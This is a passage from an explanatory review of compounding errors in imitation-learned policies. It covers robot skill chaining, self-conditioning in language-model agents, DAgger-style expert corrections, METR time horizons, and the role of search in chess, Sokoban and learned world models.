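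Even with varied training starts and the correct order and timing, π0.5 failed in 311 of its 380 RoboCombine attempts. In 104 of these, it completed the first skill and then failed at the second, so unfamiliar handoff states could still have caused those failures. In the other 207, it never completed the first skill.

Two-thirds of the remaining failures therefore happened before any handoff, so the start-state explanation doesn't cover them. The original policy completed the first skill in only 35% of attempts, although it had averaged about 83% on single skills in earlier tests. Luo and Wang's robot didn't have this trouble with its first step.

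One possible reason is that a RoboCombine scene contains the objects for both skills. A policy that learned to place a cup on a coaster may be distracted by the bread and basket needed for the second skill, much as SmolVLA reached for the wrong part of the table. The single-skill averages also come from separate tests of these models and cover all 50 skills, so they may not be a fair baseline for the skills that come first. The three controls can't distinguish these possibilities, because they change when each skill begins and which policy carries it out but keep the same objects in the scene. Running the first skill with and without the second skill's objects on the table would show how much of the loss they cause.

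## Long tasks carried out by language-model agents

Researchers can easily control exactly what went wrong earlier in a language model's task by editing the text that records its previous steps. Robot experiments rarely allow such exact control. Language models also learn by imitation, so researchers can use them to test directly whether an imitation-learned policy's mistakes cause further mistakes.

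### Text generation as imitation

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. In the first stage of training, it learns to predict each token of human-written text from the true text before it. This is behavior cloning with the logarithmic loss. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the experts are the people who wrote the text.

In use, the model continues its own text instead of text written by people. After a wrong token, it predicts every later token from a beginning that no person wrote. Researchers call this mismatch between training and use *exposure bias*, and *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) describes it as a form of compounding.

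In text, unlike in driving, many continuations can be equally good, so departing from the expert's words isn't necessarily an error. The text so far also serves as the model's memory, which therefore includes the model's earlier mistakes.

In a language-model *agent*, a program carries out the commands the model writes, such as opening a file or running a test, and adds the results to the text the model reads. A mistake can then affect both that text and the files.

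### LeCun's argument

In a debate at New York University in March 2023, the AI researcher Yann LeCun showed a slide saying that such models are "doomed". Suppose each token has a probability $\epsilon$ of making the answer wrong, and a wrong answer can never become right again. For an answer of $T$ tokens,

$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-\epsilon)^T$$

Even with an error rate of 0.1% per token, an answer of 5,000 tokens would be correct less than 1% of the time. *Infinite Time Turing Machines and their Applications* (2025) calls this drop a fundamental limitation of models that write token by token. The calculation assumes a constant error rate, so the drop doesn't depend on compounding.

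*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) uses the same formula to argue for optimism. The task length at which the chance of success falls to 50% is $\ln 0.5/\ln(1-\epsilon)$, which is 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step and 693 at 99.9%. Raising accuracy by less than one percentage point therefore makes the achievable task ten times longer.

The formula needs every token to be equally risky. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that only some tokens are key decisions. If $k$ of the $T$ tokens are key, the chance of a correct answer is about

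$$(1-e_{\text{key}})^k\,(1-e_{\text{non}})^{T-k}$$

where $e_{\text{key}}$ and $e_{\text{non}}$ are the two error rates. If 20 of 1,000 tokens are key and have a 1% error rate, and the others are safe, the chance is 82%. With a 1% error rate on all 1,000 it would be 0.004%. This helps only if key decisions become rarer as the answer gets longer. When a model adds up a long list of numbers, every addition matters.

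Errors also aren't independent. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (2024) reports that models predict the last digit of a product better after correct digits than after wrong ones, even though that digit depends only on the last digits of the numbers being multiplied. Failures also cluster by task. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, and always failed on another third. METR normally runs each task six times. If every run had an independent 50% chance of success, all six would have the same outcome on only 3% of tasks.

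The assumption that nothing can repair an error matters most for long tasks. Suppose an agent makes a mistake on 1% of its steps, but at each step has a 20% chance of finding and fixing an existing one. Its work then has at least a 95% chance of being correct at any given step, however long the task.

How often real models repair their errors depends on the feedback they get. The survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026) reports that models don't reliably correct their reasoning without outside information. In one comparison it cites, a model with 66% accuracy corrected 26.8% of its own errors, while one with 94% accuracy corrected only 16.7%, perhaps because the stronger model's remaining errors were harder to find. An agent that runs tests gets outside information, but it still has to trace a failed test to its cause. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), six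 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, tried to identify the step at which another agent's run had gone wrong. Their accuracy at identifying the exact step was 63.2% on short scientific runs but at most 26.8% on long software runs.

### Long execution with the plan supplied

Sinha and colleagues built a task that requires no planning. The model receives a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn it is given a word and has to look up the word's number, add it to a running total and report the result. Because the model is given both the plan (the words) and the knowledge it needs (the dictionary), any failure must come from carrying out the steps.

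In the first tests, models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families answered without written reasoning. All but the smallest model in each family were almost perfect on the first turn. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. A constant error rate would have to be at least 4.5% per turn to produce that result.

The researchers also scored whether the model had added correctly to *its own* previous total, so an old mistake didn't count against it again. Accuracy by this measure still declined from turn to turn, so the error rate was not constant.

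To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones, controlled how many were wrong and where the errors appeared, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even when all the earlier answers were correct, accuracy was lower than at the start, so the length of the text caused some of the decline. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose, an effect they call *self-conditioning*.

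Larger models kept the correct total for many more turns, but size solved only the first problem. Three models with over 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was flawless, but still got worse when it contained errors. The researchers suggest that the model is continuing its text in the most likely way. A text full of mistakes probably does contain more further on, so predicting more mistakes is reasonable, but it produces wrong sums. Spencer and colleagues' self-driving car, which kept braking because it had just braked, had a similar problem.

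Written reasoning removed the effect in Qwen3 models trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Prompting ordinary models to reason step by step did not remove it. The training may have made the models aim for correct answers instead of likely text. The models also worked out each turn without referring to their earlier answers, and their earlier reasoning was no longer in the input.

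Deleting old turns from an ordinary model's input also helped, because the model needs only the latest total from its past answers. It would not help a cooking robot that has to remember whether it has already added salt. Asking models to recheck their totals worked less well. The Gemma3 models improved at first but filled their context windows sooner, and the Qwen3 reasoning models sometimes made new arithmetic errors while checking.

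Reasoning also let models do more steps in a single turn. Without it, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, two very large models, could not reliably add more than six numbers at once. With it, GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, Claude 4 Sonnet could add 432, and Gemini 2.5 Pro could add 120. For one Gemma3 model, taking the most common of several direct answers helped only slightly, even when it used as many tokens as reasoning. Adding numbers involves no choice between plans, so reasoning helped here by giving the models space to work through the steps, not by letting them search for a plan.

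The researchers also read descriptions of failed runs from more realistic benchmarks. They estimated that 20% of failures in GAIA, 33% in WebShop and 48% in ALFWorld resembled self-conditioning, for example when an agent kept repeating an unsuccessful search. These figures depend on the researchers' interpretation of the runs, and an agent can also repeat itself because it cannot come up with a better action.

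### Related tests in 2026

Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, used a smaller model from the same Qwen3 family, without reasoning, but scored several parts of each step separately. This showed differences that a single failure rate for the whole task would hide. The model processed 400 records, numbering each one, adding two integers and flagging any code it had already seen. It never misnumbered a record in 8,000 steps, and its error rate on the additions stayed at roughly 0.4%. Its error rate on repeated codes rose from 0.19% in the first half to 1.1% in the second, partly because some repeats were much further apart in the second half.

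Serval then added 10 to the model's record number once, in the middle of a run. In all 20 runs, the model continued counting from the wrong number. When each later message began with the correct number, all 20 runs recovered within two steps. Although the model didn't detect the false number, it could continue from a correct one, so an accurate outside record repaired the error without any change to the policy.

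Newer reasoning models also lose track of long histories. In *When Context Changes* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol received a starting state and 2,048 operations in order, and had to name the item that ended up in a particular slot. It was right in 9 of 40 cases, and in all 40 when the prompt listed the final contents instead. The history contained none of the model's own mistakes, so self-conditioning can't explain these failures.

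*LongDS-Bench* (2026) tests data analysis over many turns. Depending on the model, problems with history and state caused from 52% (GPT-5.4) to 69% (Kimi-K2.6) of failures. The most common problem was a step that was correct in itself but used a wrong result from earlier. Such errors make the final answer wrong even if the model does not become more likely to make new mistakes. Sinha and colleagues' turn-by-turn score would count these steps as correct.

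The program around a model also affects how well it performs on long tasks. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests models on writing code for working 3D worlds. At 13 steps, GPT-6 Astra scored about a fifth as high as on short sequences, but its scores declined much less when it worked through the coding tool Codex CLI.

### Corrections from a stronger model

DAgger suits language models because the expert can be another model, so labeling takes computing time instead of human attention. In *on-policy distillation*, a student model writes an answer, and a stronger teacher model gives its probabilities for the next token at every point in that answer. Training then moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's. In ordinary distillation, the student copies text that the teacher wrote, so the training data never shows what the teacher would do after one of the student's mistakes. On-policy labels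 are only as good as the teacher's predictions on flawed text, and a teacher that self-conditions may give high probability to continuing the error.

*Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (Lauffer, Deng et al., 2025) adapted the idea to agents that fix software bugs, which can take up to 80 turns. The student starts the task, and at a random turn within the first 30 the expert takes over and finishes it. In one run, the student spent 29 turns failing to find a bug before the expert found and fixed it. Because the expert finishes the task, the researchers could test the result and keep only the runs that passed. They then trained the student on the expert's part of those runs. The method resembles HG-DAgger with random takeovers, but it lacks DAgger's guarantee because most of the later states come from the expert.

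The researchers first measured how far a cloned student drifts from its expert. They used a second model to turn whole transcripts from both on ten problems into lists of numbers, then measured the distance between the two sets. The distance rose sharply from about turn 10 to turn 30 and kept growing after that. This shows that covariate shift increases during a run, but it doesn't measure the harm, because a student can take a different route and still fix the bug.

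The table shows how many problems a student with 32 billion parameters solved on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. The student's expert was Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

| Additional training data | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None | 31.2% |
| 3,000 expert runs | 36.0% |
| 961 expert runs and 961 corrected runs | 39.0% |
| 2,000 expert runs and 961 corrected runs | 40.0% |
| The same, without masking the student's actions | 31.8% |
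| The same, without removing repetitive runs | 36.4% |

Replacing some expert runs with corrected ones gave a better result with fewer runs in total. The gap between 36% and 39% is only 15 problems, so part of it may be due to chance, but a smaller student also gained more from corrections than from copying. Corrections worked best when mixed with complete expert runs. DAgger similarly keeps its original demonstrations.

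The data needed careful filtering. Training on the student's own actions before the takeover removed nearly all the benefit, even though every run had ended in success. Some successful runs also contained long loops of rereading the same files, which the student learned to imitate. Training only on the student's own successful runs made the 32-billion-parameter model much worse. This method is a crude substitute for reinforcement learning because it doesn't teach the model to avoid the mistakes made in failed runs.

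Training with corrections didn't reduce the share of failures in which the agent got stuck. After either kind of training, about 18% of failed runs ended without a proposed fix, and in about half of those the agent was stuck in a loop.

### How long a task agents can complete

The best current agents learn from human text and then train by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results, so they practice from states that their own actions created. Researchers proposed this remedy for exposure bias as early as 2015. Agents also write out reasoning and use tools that report errors. Since these agents are not purely cloned reactive policies, their success on long tasks doesn't show that copying alone is enough.

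METR evaluates language-model agents by their *time horizon*, the length of task at which an agent succeeds half the time. It measures length by the time a skilled person would need, not by the number of decisions $T$. METR says that agents usually finish successful tasks several times faster than people, partly because they take fewer actions. It also doesn't count 1,000 separate one-hour problems as a 1,000-hour task, so a longer horizon means harder, more connected work, not just more steps.

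GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives horizons of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 is wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR's test had few tasks that were long enough.

In November 2026, METR published new measurements on much longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), models including GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and this time horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months.

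These results are hard to reconcile with LeCun's assumptions. If a week-long task took an agent 100,000 tokens, a 50% success rate would require fewer than one fatal error in 144,000 tokens. It seems more likely that most wrong tokens do no lasting harm and that agents repair many of the others.

The trend is more certain than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that different ways of handling uncertain human times changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Task length is also an uneven measure of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is a much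 smaller step in difficulty than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

Agents do worse on tasks whose results can't be checked automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. The article adds that reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm. This fits the view that a lack of feedback limits these agents, although judgment may also be difficult for other reasons.

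### A constant or a rising failure rate

Repeated runs of METR's tasks give some evidence that an agent's failure rate rises during a task. Besides the test on pairs of runs, Zhao cites an analysis that required an agent to succeed in all four runs of a task. If the failure rate were constant within each task, this requirement would cut the 50% horizon to a quarter. The horizon fell by a factor of only about 2.3 to 2.4 on average, which is what a rising rate would produce.

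This evidence is inconclusive. When Zhao used only tasks that people had completed and timed, none of ten leading models in METR's newer data showed a clear rise. Nguyen and Fithian's results also cast doubt on human time as a consistent measure of difficulty for AI. The step-by-step experiments, which avoid this problem, found a rising error rate in models that answer directly, but Serval's results show that it need not rise for every part of a task.

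The uncertainty matters most when people need high reliability. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours, a constant failure rate implies 99% success on tasks of about 35 minutes. The falling failure rate that Hamilton fitted to METR's data, with $k = 0.6$, implies about two minutes. Ord points out that METR's own curve fits the data about as well as Hamilton's but gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long.

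## Telling missing search from missing data

To find out what a failing policy lacks, researchers have to change one thing about the policy or its task and see whether performance improves. The changes in this table should affect performance differently depending on whether the policy lacks data or feedback, memory, or search.

| Change | If data or feedback is missing | If memory is missing | If search is missing |
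|---|---|---|---|
| More varied starting states | Large gain, if they resemble the states the policy reaches | Little gain | Little gain on problems that need a new plan |
| Corrections of the policy's own mistakes | Large gain | Little gain, because the labels depend on a past the policy can't see | Gain on the corrected problems, little on new ones |
| Longer context | No gain, or a loss | Gain, with enough data to learn from | No gain, unless the policy uses the space to compare options |
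| Correct plan supplied | Little gain | Gain only if the plan also tracks progress | Large gain |
| Search added at run time | Gain only if the search has better information | Little gain | Large gain, if its predictions are accurate |

Search often comes with better information, so a gain from adding search is weak evidence that the policy lacked it. Supplying a correct plan is a better test, because the plan replaces the result of the search without showing how to carry out each step.

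A policy can also lack both search and data, and then fixing only one may seem to have little effect. Suppose a robot finds the right order of steps in half of its attempts and carries out a correct order successfully 2% of the time, so it completes 1% of its tasks. Supplying the order raises this to only 2%, so search looks unimportant. But if better training raises the execution rate to 80%, supplying the order raises success from 40% to 80%.

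The RoboCombine failures seem to come mostly from missing data, since most attempts failed even with the correct order and timing, and more varied starting states helped a lot. Zeng and colleagues' robot, which kept realigning a table leg even after corrections, lacked memory.

The language models in Sinha and colleagues' adding task already had the complete plan, so missing search can't explain their failures. Written reasoning still helped, so the models seem to have lacked computation, a cause that has no column in the table.

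### When the instruction gives the order

In all of these cases, the instruction or the demonstrations fixed the order of the steps, so the failures aren't evidence that the systems needed to search for an order. A robot may still need to search for something else, such as a collision-free path for its arm.

Fixing a failure with more data also doesn't show that search is unnecessary. Suppose the kitchen robot is told only to fetch a cup, and an open drawer blocks the cupboard door. The robot has to discover that it must close the drawer first. Practicing each skill from more varied starts would make it better at closing drawers and picking up cups, but wouldn't necessarily teach it which to do first. So we can't tell from the RoboCombine repair whether a reactive policy could discover a new order.

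Testing that requires problems whose solutions are new and not part of the instruction, and an experiment that varies search or computation directly.

### Chess with and without search

Chess meets the first requirement, because almost every game soon reaches a new position and nobody tells the player what to do. Chess also favors search, because the rules give an exact model of each move's effect.

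The Leela and AlphaZero networks gained hundreds of rating points from a search with 400 simulations per move. Ruoss and colleagues also tested an intermediate version, which evaluates the position after each legal move and picks the move that scores best. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports the same comparison for two later networks. The table gives Elo ratings, with the share of puzzles solved in brackets. The two studies ran separate tournaments, so the most reliable comparisons are within a row.

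| | One pass | Compares single moves | 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 (56.1%) | 1992 (82.0%) | 2470 (95.6%) |
| Leela, in Ruoss and colleagues | 2292 (88.6%) | 2418 (95.9%) | 2858 (99.6%) |
| Leela, convolutional network | 2096 (82.1%) | 2168 (92.5%) | – |
| Leela, Chessformer | 2374 (93.5%) | 2466 (97.2%) | – |

Search adds 566 points to the Leela network that Ruoss and colleagues tested. Comparing single moves accounts for 126 of them, and looking further ahead accounts for the rest. Even the one-move comparison uses a different output of the network and about 20 times as much computation, so it doesn't isolate the effect of search.

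Improving a reactive policy can help more than adding a shallow search. Chessformer is a transformer that represents each of the 64 squares separately, and Monroe and colleagues trained it on games that Leela had played with search. In one pass, it outplayed the older convolutional network even when that network compared every legal move, while using about a thirtieth of the computation. Search was still useful, though, and putting Chessformer inside the full Leela engine added over 100 points to the engine's strength.

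Differences in data can look like a benefit of search. When Ruoss and colleagues trained small networks to copy Stockfish's chosen move, the networks solved 65.7% of puzzles, while networks that learned to score every legal move solved 83.3%. But scoring every move had also produced about 15.3 billion training examples, compared with 530 million. When they trained both kinds of network on equal amounts of data, the results largely confirmed that the extra data explained the gap.

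A network that learned from games played with search faces covariate shift when it plays without search. Miłosz and colleagues tested whether feedback could replace search by having Chessformer play itself without search, 1,024 games at a time, and training it on the results for 2,000 steps. Their best version gained about 17 points, with a margin of error of 8, and puzzle accuracy rose by about one percentage point.

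That gain is tiny compared with what search adds, which suggests that covariate shift isn't the main reason these networks play worse without search. Feedback may be able to do more than this, since the training was short and changed the network only slightly. But the 17 points are the best result from many configurations, so some of the gain is probably luck.

More data of the wrong kind made the network play worse. Training the same network on puzzles alone raised its puzzle accuracy to 96.8% but lowered its rating by 258 points.

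They also found that the original network's accuracy falls as forced checkmates get longer. It solved 99.9% of mates in one move, 98.8% in two, 92.6% in three, 77.2% in four and 58.0% in five. A longer mate gives the network more chances to go wrong, but this can't be the only reason for the decline. After a correct first move, a mate in five becomes a mate in four. If that position is as hard as a typical mate in four, a 58% success rate implies that the network finds the first move only about 75% of the time. The same calculation gives 99% for the first move of a mate in two.

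Single decisions therefore seem to get harder as their consequences move further away, which we'd expect if search is missing. But deep mates may also be rarer in the training data, so we can't tell from the decline alone whether it comes from missing search or missing data.

### Choosing between reacting and planning

In *When to Plan*, Labiosa and Hanna trained a small controller to choose, at each decision, between one reactive step and a short, medium or long plan. The controller receives the distance to the goal, its last choice and a measure of the reactive policy's uncertainty, along with a short history of all three. The table compares its average time spent planning and acting with that of systems that always make the same choice. Lower is better.

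| | Learned choice | Always react | Short plans | Medium plans | Long plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing boxes | 24.3 | 133.0 | 306.1 | 44.7 | 59.8 |
| Key and door | 25.1 | 135.2 | 126.7 | 27.2 | 32.0 |
| Robot arm | 12.2 | 132.4 | 51.0 | 70.7 | 30.0 |
| Maze | 19.3 | 56.2 | 89.6 | 37.8 | 24.5 |
| Open navigation | 39.6 | 140.8 | 41.2 | 45.4 | 46.9 |

Always reacting did badly, as expected given the reactive policy's limited training. More surprisingly, short plans did worse than not planning at all in the box task and the maze. A short search can't find a solution that takes more moves than it looks ahead, and in the box task it can get a box permanently stuck in a corner.

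Labiosa and Hanna then supplied the missing data. In three of the environments, they recorded the planner's actions during training and trained the reactive policy to copy them. The controller planned less and less, and by the end of training it relied entirely on the reactive policy. The controller also learned not to plan when the reactive policy's training data included all the tasks from the start.

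In these environments the reactive policy lacked data, and search at run time was one way to make up for it. But search also produced the data, and the tasks came from a small fixed set. The experiment therefore shows that a reactive policy can learn a planner's solutions to problems the planner has already solved, but not that the policy could solve a new layout without planning.

### More computation without an explicit search

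Ghugare, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Iterative Computation in Reinforcement Learning*, varied how long a network computes before each action. Their network repeats the same block of calculations, so extra rounds add computation without adding parameters. The surrounding program doesn't generate or compare plans.

The researchers trained agents by reinforcement learning on short tasks and tested them on longer ones. In one version of a box-moving game, training required moving boxes only between neighboring quarters of the board, while the test required moving them to the diagonally opposite quarter. With five rounds of computation, the network reached a success rate of 97.4% on one of the hardest box tasks. An ordinary network of similar size reached 37%, and a deep network with about five times as many parameters reached 58%. On an easier box task, the deep network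 did almost as well, with 93.8% against 95.5%.

More computation could have helped simply by producing better practice data. To check this, Ghugare and colleagues had one agent play while a second learned only from the first agent's experience. When the player used one round of computation and the learner used five, the learner's performance rose sharply, even though the player did poorly. When they reversed the roles, the one-round learner did worse than a one-round agent learning from its own play. The one-round player's data therefore contained most of what the five-round learner needed, and the extra rounds let the learner use it. The reversed result is less clear, because learning from another agent's experience is itself difficult.

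The researchers also let the one-round network make the first few moves and then switched to the five-round network. The loss grew with the number of moves before the switch and was largest in the first half of a run. This resembles recoverability in DAgger, with the five-round network as the expert. Too many poor early moves can leave a position that even the better network hasn't learned to repair.

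A theorem in the same paper shows that such gaps can be unavoidable. Suppose some policies can compute for about $t(n)$ steps on an input of length $n$, while others are limited to $g(n)$ steps, where $g(n)$ grows more slowly than $t(n)/\log t(n)$. For some problem, the best policy with the tighter limit performs perfectly on all the training tasks but does arbitrarily worse than the best policy overall on infinitely many longer ones. The theorem shows only that such problems exist, not whether a particular robot task is one of them.

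A network can use extra computation for something other than search. The largest gain was in Lights Out, a puzzle in which pressing a switch also flips its neighbors. On a grid of 4 by 5 switches, the five-round network succeeded 71.9% of the time, and the others succeeded less than 1% of the time. But Lights Out can be solved with linear algebra, which takes many steps of calculation and doesn't involve comparing plans. The results therefore support the claim that long new tasks can require more computation per action, but not the stronger claim that they require search.

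### From near goals to distant ones

A policy can also handle longer tasks if it represents distance in a suitable way. Myers, Ji and Eysenbach (2025), in *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, asked when a policy that has learned to reach nearby goals will also reach distant ones. Suppose $d(s,g)$ is the policy's estimate of how far goal $g$ is from state $s$, and that it obeys the triangle inequality for every waypoint $w$:

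$$d(s,g) \le d(s,w) + d(w,g)$$

The distance from $s$ to $g$ may differ from the distance back, as on a one-way street. The policy picks the action that leaves the smallest estimated distance to the goal. If a waypoint lies on a shortest route to the goal, an action that makes the best progress toward the waypoint also makes the best progress toward the goal. A planner that supplies such waypoints therefore doesn't improve the policy. The researchers call this property *planning invariance*.

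If a policy takes the same action for a goal as for a waypoint on the way to it, and acts optimally whenever the goal is within some distance $c$, then it provably acts optimally for all goals. The proof repeatedly doubles the distance. A goal up to $2c$ away has a waypoint within $c$. The policy already acts optimally for that waypoint, and it takes the same action for the goal, so it acts optimally for the goal too.

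In simulation, Myers and colleagues trained a four-legged "ant" in a maze and a humanoid on goals up to 10 meters away. The table shows what fraction of its success rate each policy kept when the distance to the goal doubled.

| | 5 to 10 m | 15 to 30 m | 25 to 50 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, with triangle inequality | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.25 |
| Ant, standard network | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Humanoid, with triangle inequality | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.24 |
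| Humanoid, standard network | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.16 |

The constraint greatly extended the ant's range, but not indefinitely. In a simpler navigation task, adding a planner at run time didn't improve the policy that generalized best, so missing search wasn't what limited that policy.

The theorem assumes that the policy can reach every nearby goal from every starting state. The route to a distant goal is then new, but every stretch of it is familiar. This supports the objection that a policy has to cover states, not sequences, but supports it less when a new order of actions creates an unfamiliar state. If the policy scores actions one by one and chooses the one with the smallest estimated distance to the goal, it is also doing a minimal search, like the one-move comparison in chess.

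### Search inside the network

All these experiments vary the search visible from outside the network. A network called once per action may also search internally, so a policy that looks reactive may succeed by searching.

The strongest evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them. *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues) studies a 1.28-million-parameter network that learned the game by reinforcement learning. The network is recurrent, so it carries information from one move to the next. It often paces in circles before it touches a box. When the researchers gave it the starting position several times before letting it move, it solved more levels.

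They then traced how the network forms its plans. Some groups of internal signals represent moves the agent will make soon, and others represent later moves. Learned connections extend a route square by square, which requires some knowledge of where each move leads. Signals for competing directions suppress each other until one remains, and when the researchers removed the connections responsible for this suppression, the network could no longer settle on a direction. If a route runs into a wall, a negative signal travels back along the route and cancels it. Without that signal, the agent ignored the wall.

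This comes close to generating alternatives, evaluating them and choosing among them. Taufeeque and colleagues call the network a concrete example of a mesa-optimizer. The evidence for evaluation is the weakest, as they report finding only "sort of a value function". Competition between directions at one square also falls short of comparing complete plans. Sokoban's grid makes it easy for a network to lay out a route on an internal map, and this network learned by trial and error, so we may not be able to infer much from it about cloned robot policies.

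In chess, the evidence supports look-ahead more than search. Jenner and colleagues (2024) found that a Leela network represents the move it will play after the opponent's reply. One connection carries information from that later move's square back to the square of the current move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) built on this by testing puzzles that the network got wrong although its middle layers had found the answer. In 61.6% of these, cutting that one connection affected the correct move more than cutting the other 4,095 connections in the same part of the network.

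The network had therefore looked ahead in these puzzles, but its last layers replaced the solution with another move, usually a safer one. When Sandmann and colleagues adjusted a late layer to give less weight to the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of these puzzles without any search. Leela's usual search also solved them. In 97.0% of cases, the network's estimate of its winning chances was higher after the correct move than after the move it chose, so comparing just those two moves would usually have been enough to pick the correct one.

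This complicates the last row of the prediction table. Added search improved the result even though the network had already found the answer, so a gain from search doesn't show that a network can't look ahead.

A network that looks ahead isn't necessarily searching, because it may follow one promising line without comparing it with others. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* reports "parallel reasoning" in a Leela network, which would be closer to search if the network compares the parallel lines. Leela's network also learned by imitating a search, so finding look-ahead in it doesn't show that training on long tasks in general would produce look-ahead.

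### Planning with a learned model

Robots usually have to learn the model they plan with, and its errors compound in much the same way as a cloned policy's.

Suppose a model predicts the next state with an error of at most $\mu$, and the real world can stretch the difference between two states by a factor of up to $L$ per step. If the prediction is off by $e_k$ after $k$ steps, the next step can stretch this error to $Le_k$ and add a new error of $\mu$, so

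$$e_{k+1} \le Le_k + \mu$$

Starting from a known state, where $e_0 = 0$, this gives

$$e_k \le \mu\,(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{k-1}) = \mu\,\frac{L^k-1}{L-1}$$

for $L \ne 1$, and $e_k \le k\mu$ for $L=1$. With an error of 1 centimeter per step and $L = 0.9$, the total never exceeds 10 centimeters. With $L = 1$, it can reach 50 centimeters after 50 steps. With $L = 1.1$, it can reach 16 centimeters after 10 steps and 11.6 meters after 50.

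The bound requires the model to be accurate in the states it predicts as well as the states in its data. After a few steps, the model may predict a state it never trained on and then predict the next state from there, so covariate shift also occurs inside the planner. *When to Plan* cites earlier work in which learned models generalized better than reactive policies, so planning may still help with unfamiliar tasks. But *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) lists compounding prediction errors among the field's open challenges.

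Frequent replanning limits the damage, because each new observation replaces the predicted state with the real one. Suppose a van plans 50 steps ahead with $L = 1.1$ but observes and replans every five steps. It strays at most about 6 centimeters from the position predicted in its current plan. If it carried out the whole plan without new observations, it could stray up to 11.6 meters.

When Labiosa and Hanna added random noise to the agent's actions, the agent chose long plans less often because its planner carried out each plan to the end without replanning. Even a low level of noise cut the share of long plans from about 20% of choices to 5%. The share of reactive steps, which respond to every new state, rose from about 45% to 70%.

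Replanning helps less when the right action now depends on something far ahead. If one of two roads ends at a closed bridge 50 steps away, the choice between them depends on the van's least accurate predictions, and the van may be unable to turn back later. Replanning also doesn't correct an error that the model makes every time, such as overestimating the van's grip on snow.
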